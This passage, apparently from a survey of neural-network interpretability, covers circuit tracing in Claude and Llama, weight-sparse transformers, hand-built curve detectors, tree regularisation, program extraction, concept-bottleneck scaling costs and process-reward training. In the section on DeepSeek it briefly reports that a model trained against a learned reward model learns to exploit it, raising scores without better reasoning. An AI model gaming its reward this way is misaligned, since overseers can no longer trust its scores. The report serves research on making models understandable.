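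Lindsey and colleagues describe the limits of their method. It gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from those successes. The features only approximate the model's neurons, so each explanation includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Anthropic adds that tracing even a short prompt took a person several hours. The addition result is good evidence about what Claude does on sums like this one, particularly because the swap worked in a very different setting. But it is not a full account of Claude's arithmetic in the way that the modulo-113 result is for the small network.

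### How Llama works out months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers "what month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Language models represent months as points on a circle, so the small networks suggest that Llama might start at August and turn halfway round, but the researchers tested this and found that it does not.

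Feucht and colleagues used interchange interventions, with training to find which directions in Llama's activations to swap while leaving the model's weights unchanged. For example, successfully swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" makes Llama answer December. Such swaps worked almost every time just before the neurons in layer 18 act. Just after, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that these neurons combine the month with the number of months to add. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The researchers could not find a circle of months in layer 18 at the position where Llama produces its answer, and one appeared there only in layers 22 to 25.

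To test whether the intermediate result was an ordinary number, researchers took activations from the prompt "6+8=" and put them into questions about months. Llama answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. For weekdays and hours, the swap worked at least 40% of the time. They also put activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. Llama tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. Questions with totals of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both totals mean September.

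The reverse test also helped explain some of Llama's mistakes. Llama often gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for instance. When Llama answered a question about months incorrectly, the swap still produced the correct total 63% of the time. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the total back to a month, which couldn't be determined from the wrong answer alone.

The addition itself resembles the clock. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, describes how Llama represents a number by its position on several circles. Each circle shows the remainder after division by a different number, such as 2, 5, 10 or 100. For 6 + 8, Llama computes that the total leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2 and 4 when divided by 5 or 10. The circles for small divisors probably make the result more precise,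 since 14 and 15 are less than four degrees apart on the circle for 100 but on opposite sides of the circle for 2. These divisors suit decimal numbers, but Llama also uses them for months, which repeat every 12, and weekdays, which repeat every 7.

Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, do most of this computation. Switching them off cut Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead cut it only to 86%. This smaller drop was mostly on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers may have missed some neurons that handle the larger circles.

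*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding a general mechanism like this one gives people a reason to trust the model on untested additions, as long as the model keeps using that mechanism. That seems right for the sum, but it does not extend to the month, because Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama converts the total back into a month, where many of the errors arise. They also did not study subtraction or other models. When they tried to steer Llama's answers by moving points around the circles, they needed changes about ten times larger than the natural values, and Goodfire accepts that this leaves the account incomplete.

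Goodfire also says that the team would not have found the mechanism without earlier work showing that language models represent numbers on circles. Discovery depends on existing ideas about what to look for, though less strictly than imposition does. The natural guess from earlier work was wrong here, and the tests could show that. If someone had used IIT to make Llama rotate a 12-month circle, training would have pushed it away from the mechanism it already used for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

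### Rebuilding a component by hand

The interventions described so far involve changing a network and checking whether the result matches a prediction. A more demanding test is to build the described mechanism from scratch and compare it with the original. This can reveal a step missing from a description that sounds complete, because the copy won't work until someone supplies that step.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the algorithm behind the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Curve detectors are neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether neurons in such networks had meanings. The team's earlier article, *Curve Detectors*, explains why curves were a good test case. Most researchers already accepted that the first layer of an image network often detects edges, and a curve is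 only a little more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, so the team could test the neurons on as many as they needed.

"Curve Circuits" studies the weights that lead into a network's curve detectors and works out how the network builds them from simpler detectors for lines and edges. The paper then uses these ideas to write a second network by hand, without training it. Across a range of sizes and angles, the handwritten neurons responded to computer-drawn curves approximately as the trained ones did.

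This step combines discovery and imposition, because the team turned a discovered algorithm into one that people could specify completely. The copy also partly answers Rudin's objection to explanations made after the fact, since it could almost replace the original, at least for one component. However, the match was only approximate and concerned what the neurons respond to, so the claim that the natural neurons work the same way also relies on the team's study of the weights.

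A newer study replaces a much larger part of the computation, with less work by hand. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how networks represent the order of things. If a network represented a sentence by simply adding up vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look identical. McCoy and colleagues proposed that networks instead combine each word with its role, in the form

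$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here f_i is a vector for a word, r_i is a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. W and b convert the total into the format the network uses. The researchers fitted the vectors, W and b to the network's own representations. They then replaced those representations with the equation's results and fed them into the rest of the network, and the network's behaviour stayed largely the same. This worked for small networks that manipulate lists and for seven large language models.

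The researchers also used the equation to make precise edits to a network's representations. After they edited its representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The equation also worked for combinations left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, so it had not merely memorised the representations. But McCoy and colleagues chose the form of the equation in advance and let a computer fit the numbers, whereas the curve team worked out the mechanism from the weights. The equation also replaces only the part of the network that builds the representation. It does not describe how the rest of the network turns that representation into an answer.

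## Training for readable structure without choosing the algorithm

Reverse engineering takes so much work partly because ordinary training does nothing to stop a network from mixing several concepts in one neuron. Developers can make what a network learns easier to read by restricting the form of its computation during training, for example by allowing only a small number of connections. Training still determines which algorithm the network learns within those limits.

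### Holding most weights at zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models in which almost every weight is zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A zero weight is equivalent to a missing connection. Neurons in an ordinary network connect to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. With so few connections, a neuron has little scope to share a concept with many others.

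A sparse autoencoder's features are rarely active, but each may still affect thousands of others. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao explains that zero weights are a straightforward way to make the connections sparse too. The method requires training a new model, a downside he accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

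The models have roughly the design of GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After each standard weight update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and gradually reduces the share, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A weight set to zero still receives updates and can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough, so training determines which connections exist. The program also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

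### Pruning a model down to one task

Even a very sparse model has far more parts than any single task needs. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because different code follows in each case.

For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. The program gives every node a switch. A node is a single neuron, or a single number that a layer reads, writes or uses in attention. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. The program adjusts only the switches, not the weights, to reduce the sum of the task loss and a penalty for each node left on. It then keeps just enough nodes to reach a target loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about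 86%.

The nodes left on and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit. Gao and colleagues call these weights edges and measure interpretability by the number of edges, averaged over the tasks. They accept that a circuit's size is only a proxy for how well people can understand it, so they also interpreted three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret.

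### Closing a quotation

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. It uses an attention head, which gives each token in the text so far a weight that depends on how well a number at that token, the key, matches a number at the current position, the query. The head then adds up a third number from each token, the value, using those weights. The circuit works as follows:

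1. The model represents the two kinds of opening mark by different activations.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read these. One is positive for either mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
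4. A positive result raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative result raises that of a single one.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are four tokens, the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, and the query is 5. Each token's weight is proportional to e^(query × key), so the opening mark gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%. If the type is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines the answer.

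The circuit performs the task almost perfectly when the researchers switch off everything else, and the model fails when they switch off only the circuit. The two neurons and the attention head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues hope that someone could understand such a circuit without first choosing a task. Some of the circuit's nodes, but not all, kept the same meaning across all of the training text.

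### Counting brackets by averaging

A person could easily have written the quotation algorithm, but the one for closing nested lists is less obvious. A list can end with one closing bracket or two. The model averages the output of an opening-bracket detector over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. A programmer would instead keep a count, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket.

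This method has a flaw that can be predicted from its description. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested longer lists, and the full model did make this mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list made the model treat the list as nested. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also misjudged long lists, which suggests that sparse training does not cause the flaw. Sparse training made the flaw easy to find but did not prevent it, whereas interchange intervention training with a correct counting program might have.

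The bracket circuit is also harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. They doubt anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They could give only an outline of the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type.

### Circuit size, capability and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same pretraining loss, so both predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss.

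Counting edges probably overstates how much smaller sparse models' circuits are, because the same set of nodes has fewer edges when most weights are zero. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers, which left their circuits with about nine times fewer weights but slightly more nodes. These models had already learned a dense computation, however, because Zhang removed the weights after ordinary training. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained language models to be sparse from the start and counted nodes. The sparse models' circuits were smaller than a dense model's on two tasks. On a third task, only some of them were smaller, and the difference was less. Sparse training therefore seems to produce smaller circuits, though the factor of 16 may overstate the reduction.

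Drori also found a problem with the pruning. He invented a nonsense task in which "is" had to follow a sentence about a man and "when" had to follow one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Finding a small circuit that performs a task therefore does not show that the full model uses that circuit. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

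If the total number of weights stays the same and fewer of them are nonzero, circuits shrink but the model becomes less capable, with a higher pretraining loss. Making the model larger improves this trade-off. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a wider model had both a lower loss and smaller circuits, since training had more places to put the same number of connections and each neuron had fewer of them. So far, Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

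A much more serious problem is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. Better software could reduce this gap, but part of it comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method will never produce a frontier model. In a forum post announcing the work, leogao (2025) says the aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which might help people develop a general theory of cognition. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in a comment how the method would scale to circuits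 for high-level goals, which presumably involve many more than two neurons.

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Sparse models might help explain dense ones even if they cannot replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model with four layers. At each layer they added a bridge, a pair of simple maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. Training rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded hybrids, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest, for matching the dense model's output.

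The researchers then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's activation for the type of mark to its value for a single one, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit meant to make it write a colon in place of a new line had a weaker effect. Both cases were hand-picked, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They show that editing a readable variable in the sparse model can change the dense model's behaviour, but not that the dense model runs the same circuit.

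### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore asked whether people can understand a single weight across all of a model's training text. They set a weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing them. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' code model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

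They tested each rule by putting the weight back in only some places. Suppose that deleting a weight raises the average loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only where the rule applies removes 0.00035 of that increase, so the recovery is 0.875. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply removes 0.00004, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1-\text{inverse})$$

which here is the smaller of 0.875 and 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its rule applies to no more than half of the text. Without that last condition, a rule that always applied would get a perfect score and explain nothing.

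The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed a test on one new sample of text, and the share that passed a stricter test of average performance on ten new samples. Drori's two models have the same design and were trained on the same simple stories. Pythia-70m is a small dense model trained on general text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample (%) | Passed the stricter test (%) |
|---|---|---|
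| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's pair is the fairest comparison, and its sparse model has about six times the share of readable weights. The gap remained when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. Some may have failed only because the rules could refer to nearby tokens but not to meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. The rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

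Looking at single weights can reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in the code model seemed to be just a number detector. It had nine nonzero input weights, and the rules for when each one mattered distinguished between one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But these rules don't describe what the weights compute, so even a complete set would not be an algorithm.

### Penalising networks that no small tree can imitate

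An earlier method, tree regularisation, leaves the weights free and constrains the network's answers. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained networks whose predictions a small decision tree can imitate. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above some number. Training minimises

$$\lambda\,\Omega(W)+\sum_n \mathrm{loss}\big(y_n,\hat y(x_n,W)\big)$$

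The second term is the ordinary loss of a network with weights W. To compute Ω, a program fits a decision tree to the network's current predictions and calculates the average number of questions needed per patient. If half the patients need one question and half need three, Ω is 2. The larger λ is, the more strongly training favours networks that a simple tree can imitate. People specify in advance that the tree should be small, but its questions result from training.

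Like interchange intervention accuracy, Ω has no gradient that training can follow. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate Ω from the main network's weights, and used these smoother estimates in place of Ω. Training took less than twice as long as with a standard penalty.

They tested the method on speech and on the records of patients with sepsis or HIV. When they limited the imitating tree's complexity, their networks predicted better than networks with standard penalties and usually better than decision trees trained directly on the data. A sepsis specialist found it sensible that the tree for predicting who would need a ventilator used measures of breathing. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital unexpectedly gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one, which led to hypotheses about information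 missing from the data.

Matthew Barnett discussed tree regularisation in a forum post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. He saw a possible middle ground between building a model from the ground up and analysing it afterwards, using a penalty to steer training towards models people can inspect. He did not think tree regularisation itself would do much for safety, because it helps explain particular decisions and he wanted to know whether a system was running any "bad cognitive policies".

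Commenters also objected that a task such as image classification would need a tree too large for anyone to follow. Wu and colleagues' trees agreed with their networks only about 85% to 90% of the time, and one commenter asked what people should do if something went wrong in one of the remaining cases. Barnett had no good answer. Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, addressed this imperfect agreement by using separate trees for different kinds of input, which people define beforehand. But even if a tree always gave the same answers as its network, the network might reach them without using any of the tree's tests, whereas holding a weight at zero changes the computation itself.

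### Discovering concepts and then imposing them

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by first finding out what an unconstrained network has learned and then requiring a new network to use it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this for concept bottlenecks. Developers usually choose the concepts beforehand, for instance by asking people or language models to list them. Such lists can miss important concepts or include ones that no image could show, such as "warm to the touch", which one language model suggested for skin lesions.

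De Santis and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an ordinary image classifier. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1 ten images that activated it and ten that did not, and had it name the difference. GPT-4.1 then labelled about 1,000 images for each concept by whether the named thing was present. They trained a new concept layer on those labels rather than using the autoencoder's features directly as the bottleneck, because a feature may not match its name. A final layer computed the answer from a weighted sum of the concepts.

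The table compares the results when about five concepts account for at least 95% of the score for a class.

| Task | Original network (%) | Discovered concepts (%) | Best earlier method tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7 | 73.7 | 69.1 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4 | 72.8 | 64.6 |
| Everyday images (ImageNet) | 76.2 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

Using discovered concepts reduced accuracy by three to seven percentage points, much less than using concepts chosen in advance. People could also correct the resulting model. For example, it misdiagnosed one lesion because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero gave the right diagnosis.

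Leakage remains a problem. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, accuracy stayed far above chance, and with ten or more concepts per decision it was similar to accuracy with the real concepts. The network that detects the concepts is still opaque, as in Steerling-8B. Because the bottleneck is a new model, its explanations apply to its own decisions and only approximately to those of the original classifier.

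### Turning a network into a program

The most complete way to impose a discovered algorithm is to write it out as a program and run that instead of the network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for very small networks in *Opening the AI black box*. Their system, MIPS, trained recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of activations called the hidden state. It searched for the smallest network that could do a task perfectly, then simplified that network's weights without changing its answers.

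In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits. MIPS made a table of how each input moved the network from one cluster to another, then searched for the shortest formulas that reproduced the table. The resulting short Python program adds the two digits at each position and a carried bit, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1), it starts from the right. The first total is 2, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The second total is also 2, so it does the same. The third is 1, so it writes 1, and the answer is 100, or 4.

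Nobody had given MIPS this method, called a ripple-carry adder. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The program can replace the network entirely, so it meets Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The tasks were all simple operations on lists of bits or whole numbers, and Michaud and colleagues had left out any that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS failed when the hidden states were too noisy to sort into exact values, and when a network stored information as continuous quantities, as one did to find the most frequent number in a list. Language models also use continuous quantities. Even the sparse model's bracket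 circuit depends on an average that can take many values, so a method that relies on a few exact states would probably fail on it.

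## What each approach costs in capability

Any rule about a network's structure excludes some networks that training could otherwise have found, and one of those might have performed better. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of capability is unavoidable and whether it grows as models get larger. If it stays fixed, readable models would only be somewhat more expensive, but if it grows, they would be impractical for the most capable systems, which people have the most reason to understand.

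### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, gives the best-known argument that the loss in capability grows over time. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton saw that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and methods based on search and learning overtook these programs by using more computation. Chess programs that searched deeply beat programs with elaborate chess knowledge, and the same thing happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in general methods of discovery rather than what people have already discovered.

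Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, replied the same year that the argument depends on having enough data, because human knowledge has to fill the gaps where data are scarce. Some results already described support Welling. Interchange intervention training helped networks handle digits in positions they had never seen, and the knee X-ray bottleneck needed about a quarter of the usual data. But those tasks had gaps in the training data, or concepts that nearly determined the answer. General text is abundant and no list of concepts covers it, so Sutton's argument should apply most strongly to language models.

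Some readable designs do get worse with size. Gao and colleagues' survey of language models designed to be interpretable describes Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have a learned curve on every connection. People can plot these curves and sometimes replace them with formulas. Hou and colleagues (2025) found that these networks were often slower, less stable in training and less accurate than standard ones as the models or their inputs grew. The weight-sparse models in the previous section need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones. The concept module in Steerling-8B restricts the network much less, and Guide Labs has measured how the module's effect on capability changes with scale.

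### Matched models with and without a concept module

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary language models that predict the next token, diffusion models like Steerling-8B, and a version of each with the concept module. The versions with the module use the same underlying network and training data as those without it.

For each family, the team chose four compute budgets, counted in arithmetic operations. Within a budget they trained four to six models of different sizes, and gave the smaller ones more text so that every run used about the same total. Very small models lack capacity and very large ones see too little text, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. A curve through the results gives this lowest loss, L\*, for the budget C. The team then fitted a power law across the four budgets:

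$$L^*(C)=a\,C^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the loss falls as compute grows. If the module hurt performance more at larger scales, the exponent would be closer to zero with the module than without it. The compute budgets include the module's own computation, so the comparison already accounts for it.

| Family | Exponent α (90% interval) | Fall in loss from ten times the compute | Fitted floor (90% interval) |
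|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with module | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with module | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In both pairs, the loss fell faster with scale when the module was included, and the intervals for the exponents do not overlap. The module's penalty therefore shrank as models grew, but Madsen and colleagues do not conclude that it helps large models, because they used the same library of named concepts at every size. In the smallest model, the module holds 89% of the weights and, by the team's formula, takes about twice as much computation as the network it is attached to. This relative overhead shrinks quickly as models grow, which makes the improvement look steeper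 than it would be among larger models.

The experiment found no growing penalty at the budgets tested. Madsen and colleagues call the result a "small, fixed" offset, and in the company's summary they describe lines with the same slope and a small constant gap. But the offset they report is a difference between fitted exponents, which means the lines have different slopes and cannot stay a constant distance apart.

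Those budgets cover a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" that Guide Labs reports. The listed targets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, a factor of ten.

### The offset in compute

Madsen and colleagues do not say how much extra compute would make up for the offset. For a library of fixed size, by their formula, running the module adds about 3.5% to the computation for each token in an eight-billion-weight model, and the share falls as the network grows. But the team hopes to reach millions of concepts. With a million named concepts, by the same formula, the module would need almost as much computation as the rest of that model, unless developers compress the named concepts as the team did the unknown ones.

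The rest of the reduction in capability is any difference in loss that remains when two models have used equal compute. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a difference that looks small on a graph can take a lot of compute to make up. If the exponent is −0.060 and one model's loss is g times the other's, it needs g^(1/0.060) times as much compute to catch up. A model whose loss is 1% higher needs 18% more compute, and one whose loss is 5% higher needs more than twice the compute.

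The loss in capability also depends on whether the model has a remainder, the part of the network's state that no concept accounts for. The team compared models of about 1.5 billion weights with and without it. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible of four endings to a passage, the model with the remainder scored about 36% and the model without it about 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the remainder eliminated nearly half of the model's improvement over guessing. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had earlier described a design without a remainder and called its loss in capability a "fixed tax", because models with and without the module had almost the same benchmark scores at three sizes. The later test is hard to reconcile with that claim.

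A model could also keep its capability by relying more on the remainder as it grows, but that would make the module uninformative. In the small models, however, the share of the scores that came from concepts, named or unknown, rose with compute. The forecast share for Steerling-8B was 91.5%, and the measured share was 87.6%.

### From small models to Steerling-8B

The team also used its small diffusion models with the module to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which took 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, about 250 times the largest budget in the fit. For this they used a formula with a floor:

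$$L(P,D)=L_\infty+\frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here P is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large both became. The exponents α and β are separate from the one in the table. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms), and the model reached 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats means the model gave the right token about 10% less probability than the formula predicted, on a geometric average. The simpler power law predicted 2.25, which was much too low.

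This is a good forecast for such a large extrapolation, and it should help developers plan larger models of the same kind. But it does not measure how much the module reduces capability, because Guide Labs did not train an eight-billion-weight model without one. The small runs also leave it unclear which version would do better at much larger scales. The fitted floor is lower with the module in both pairs, which would mean that very large models do better with it, but the 90% interval for the floor of the diffusion model with the module runs from 0.14 to 2.47.

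Guide Labs' training of Steerling-8B shows how tests on small models can mislead. In models with about 1.5 billion weights, hiding an increasing share of the text as training went on seemed slightly better than hiding a random share throughout, so the team trained Steerling-8B that way. Around the middle of the run, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall, eventually to about a quarter below its peak. The team traced the decline to the hiding schedule and changed the schedule in the last phase of training.

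Frontier models are trained with far more compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, which is about 130 times the compute of Steerling-8B and 30,000 times that of the largest matched runs. Independent replication would be especially valuable because Guide Labs builds models like Steerling-8B and so has an interest in the result.

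### Benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size. They report that it comes within about 10% of those models' average score, although the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks, along with the scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
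|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |

The six other models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them in relative terms. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek 7B only because of its score on GSM8K; both do slightly better on the other six benchmarks combined. LLaDA is the most comparable model, since it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice the compute, and it leads by ten percentage points. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, against 54.7% for LLaDA.

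These gaps do not measure how much the module reduces capability either, because the models also differ in their data and training methods, which affect scores a great deal. In the last phase of training, Guide Labs added more mathematics and code and corrected the hiding schedule, among other changes. Steerling-8B's average on a similar set of benchmarks rose by about ten points, as much as its deficit to LLaDA. The scores show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but the matched families are much better evidence of the module's effect on capability.

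### Rewards for steps and rewards for answers

Process supervision does not restrict the network's design, but it requires labelling steps, running a reward model, and dealing with a trained model that learns to exploit that reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 paper.

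DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to produce in large numbers. Third, training a model against a learned reward model raises its scores in ways that don't improve its reasoning, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek accepted that process reward models help to rank finished answers and guide a search, but judged the benefit too small for large-scale reinforcement learning.

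DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from a base model with rewards only for the answer and its format, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 problems of an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek's reasons for not rewarding the reasoning itself concern the reward models available at the time. They do not show that a model must reason less well if it has to reason in steps people approve of. Later in 2025, the company rewarded sound reasoning when training DeepSeekMath-V2.

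Palandye and colleagues avoided learned reward models altogether, since a simple program can compare steps with a reference solution. Rewarding only steps gave their small model its best score, and most mixtures fell between the two extremes:

| Share of the reward given for steps | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7 |
| 90% | 61.1 |
| 50% | 57.4 |
| 10% | 49.3 |
| 0% | 53.8 |

The 10% mixture did worse than rewarding answers alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflicted, but they trained each version only once, so the difference could also be due to chance. The last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer, so the step reward also credits correct answers, and it adds partial credit for earlier steps. Partial credit probably matters most for a weak model that seldom solves a whole problem. The result is therefore compatible with DeepSeek's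 experience with a far larger model.

Neither kind of reward alone made the reasoning more coherent. In the small sample described earlier, 56% of the untrained model's solutions were logically well formed. That share was lower after training on steps alone or answers alone, and only slightly higher with the 90% mixture.

### Learning to check steps from final answers

Developers may not need to label steps to train a model that can judge them. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge other models' solutions. The judge reasons in writing, labels each step as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only the final verdict, but when that verdict is right, it reinforces everything the judge wrote beforehand, including the step labels.

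Training on 3,200 solutions labelled this way raised a four-billion-weight model's score for finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions from 60.3 to 85.2. The reward model described earlier, which was trained on human step labels, scored 56.5 on the same measure. In a test with a related model, training raised the score by 13.9 points when the judge reasoned in writing before labelling, but by only 0.7 when it gave labels alone.

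Fan and colleagues explain the effect with an inequality:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the written reasoning Z carries about the step labels Y, beyond what the judge's first reading R contains. On the right, the first term is how uncertain the correct verdict D is after that first reading. The second is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate P_e, and the third is how uncertain the verdict would remain even if someone knew every step label.

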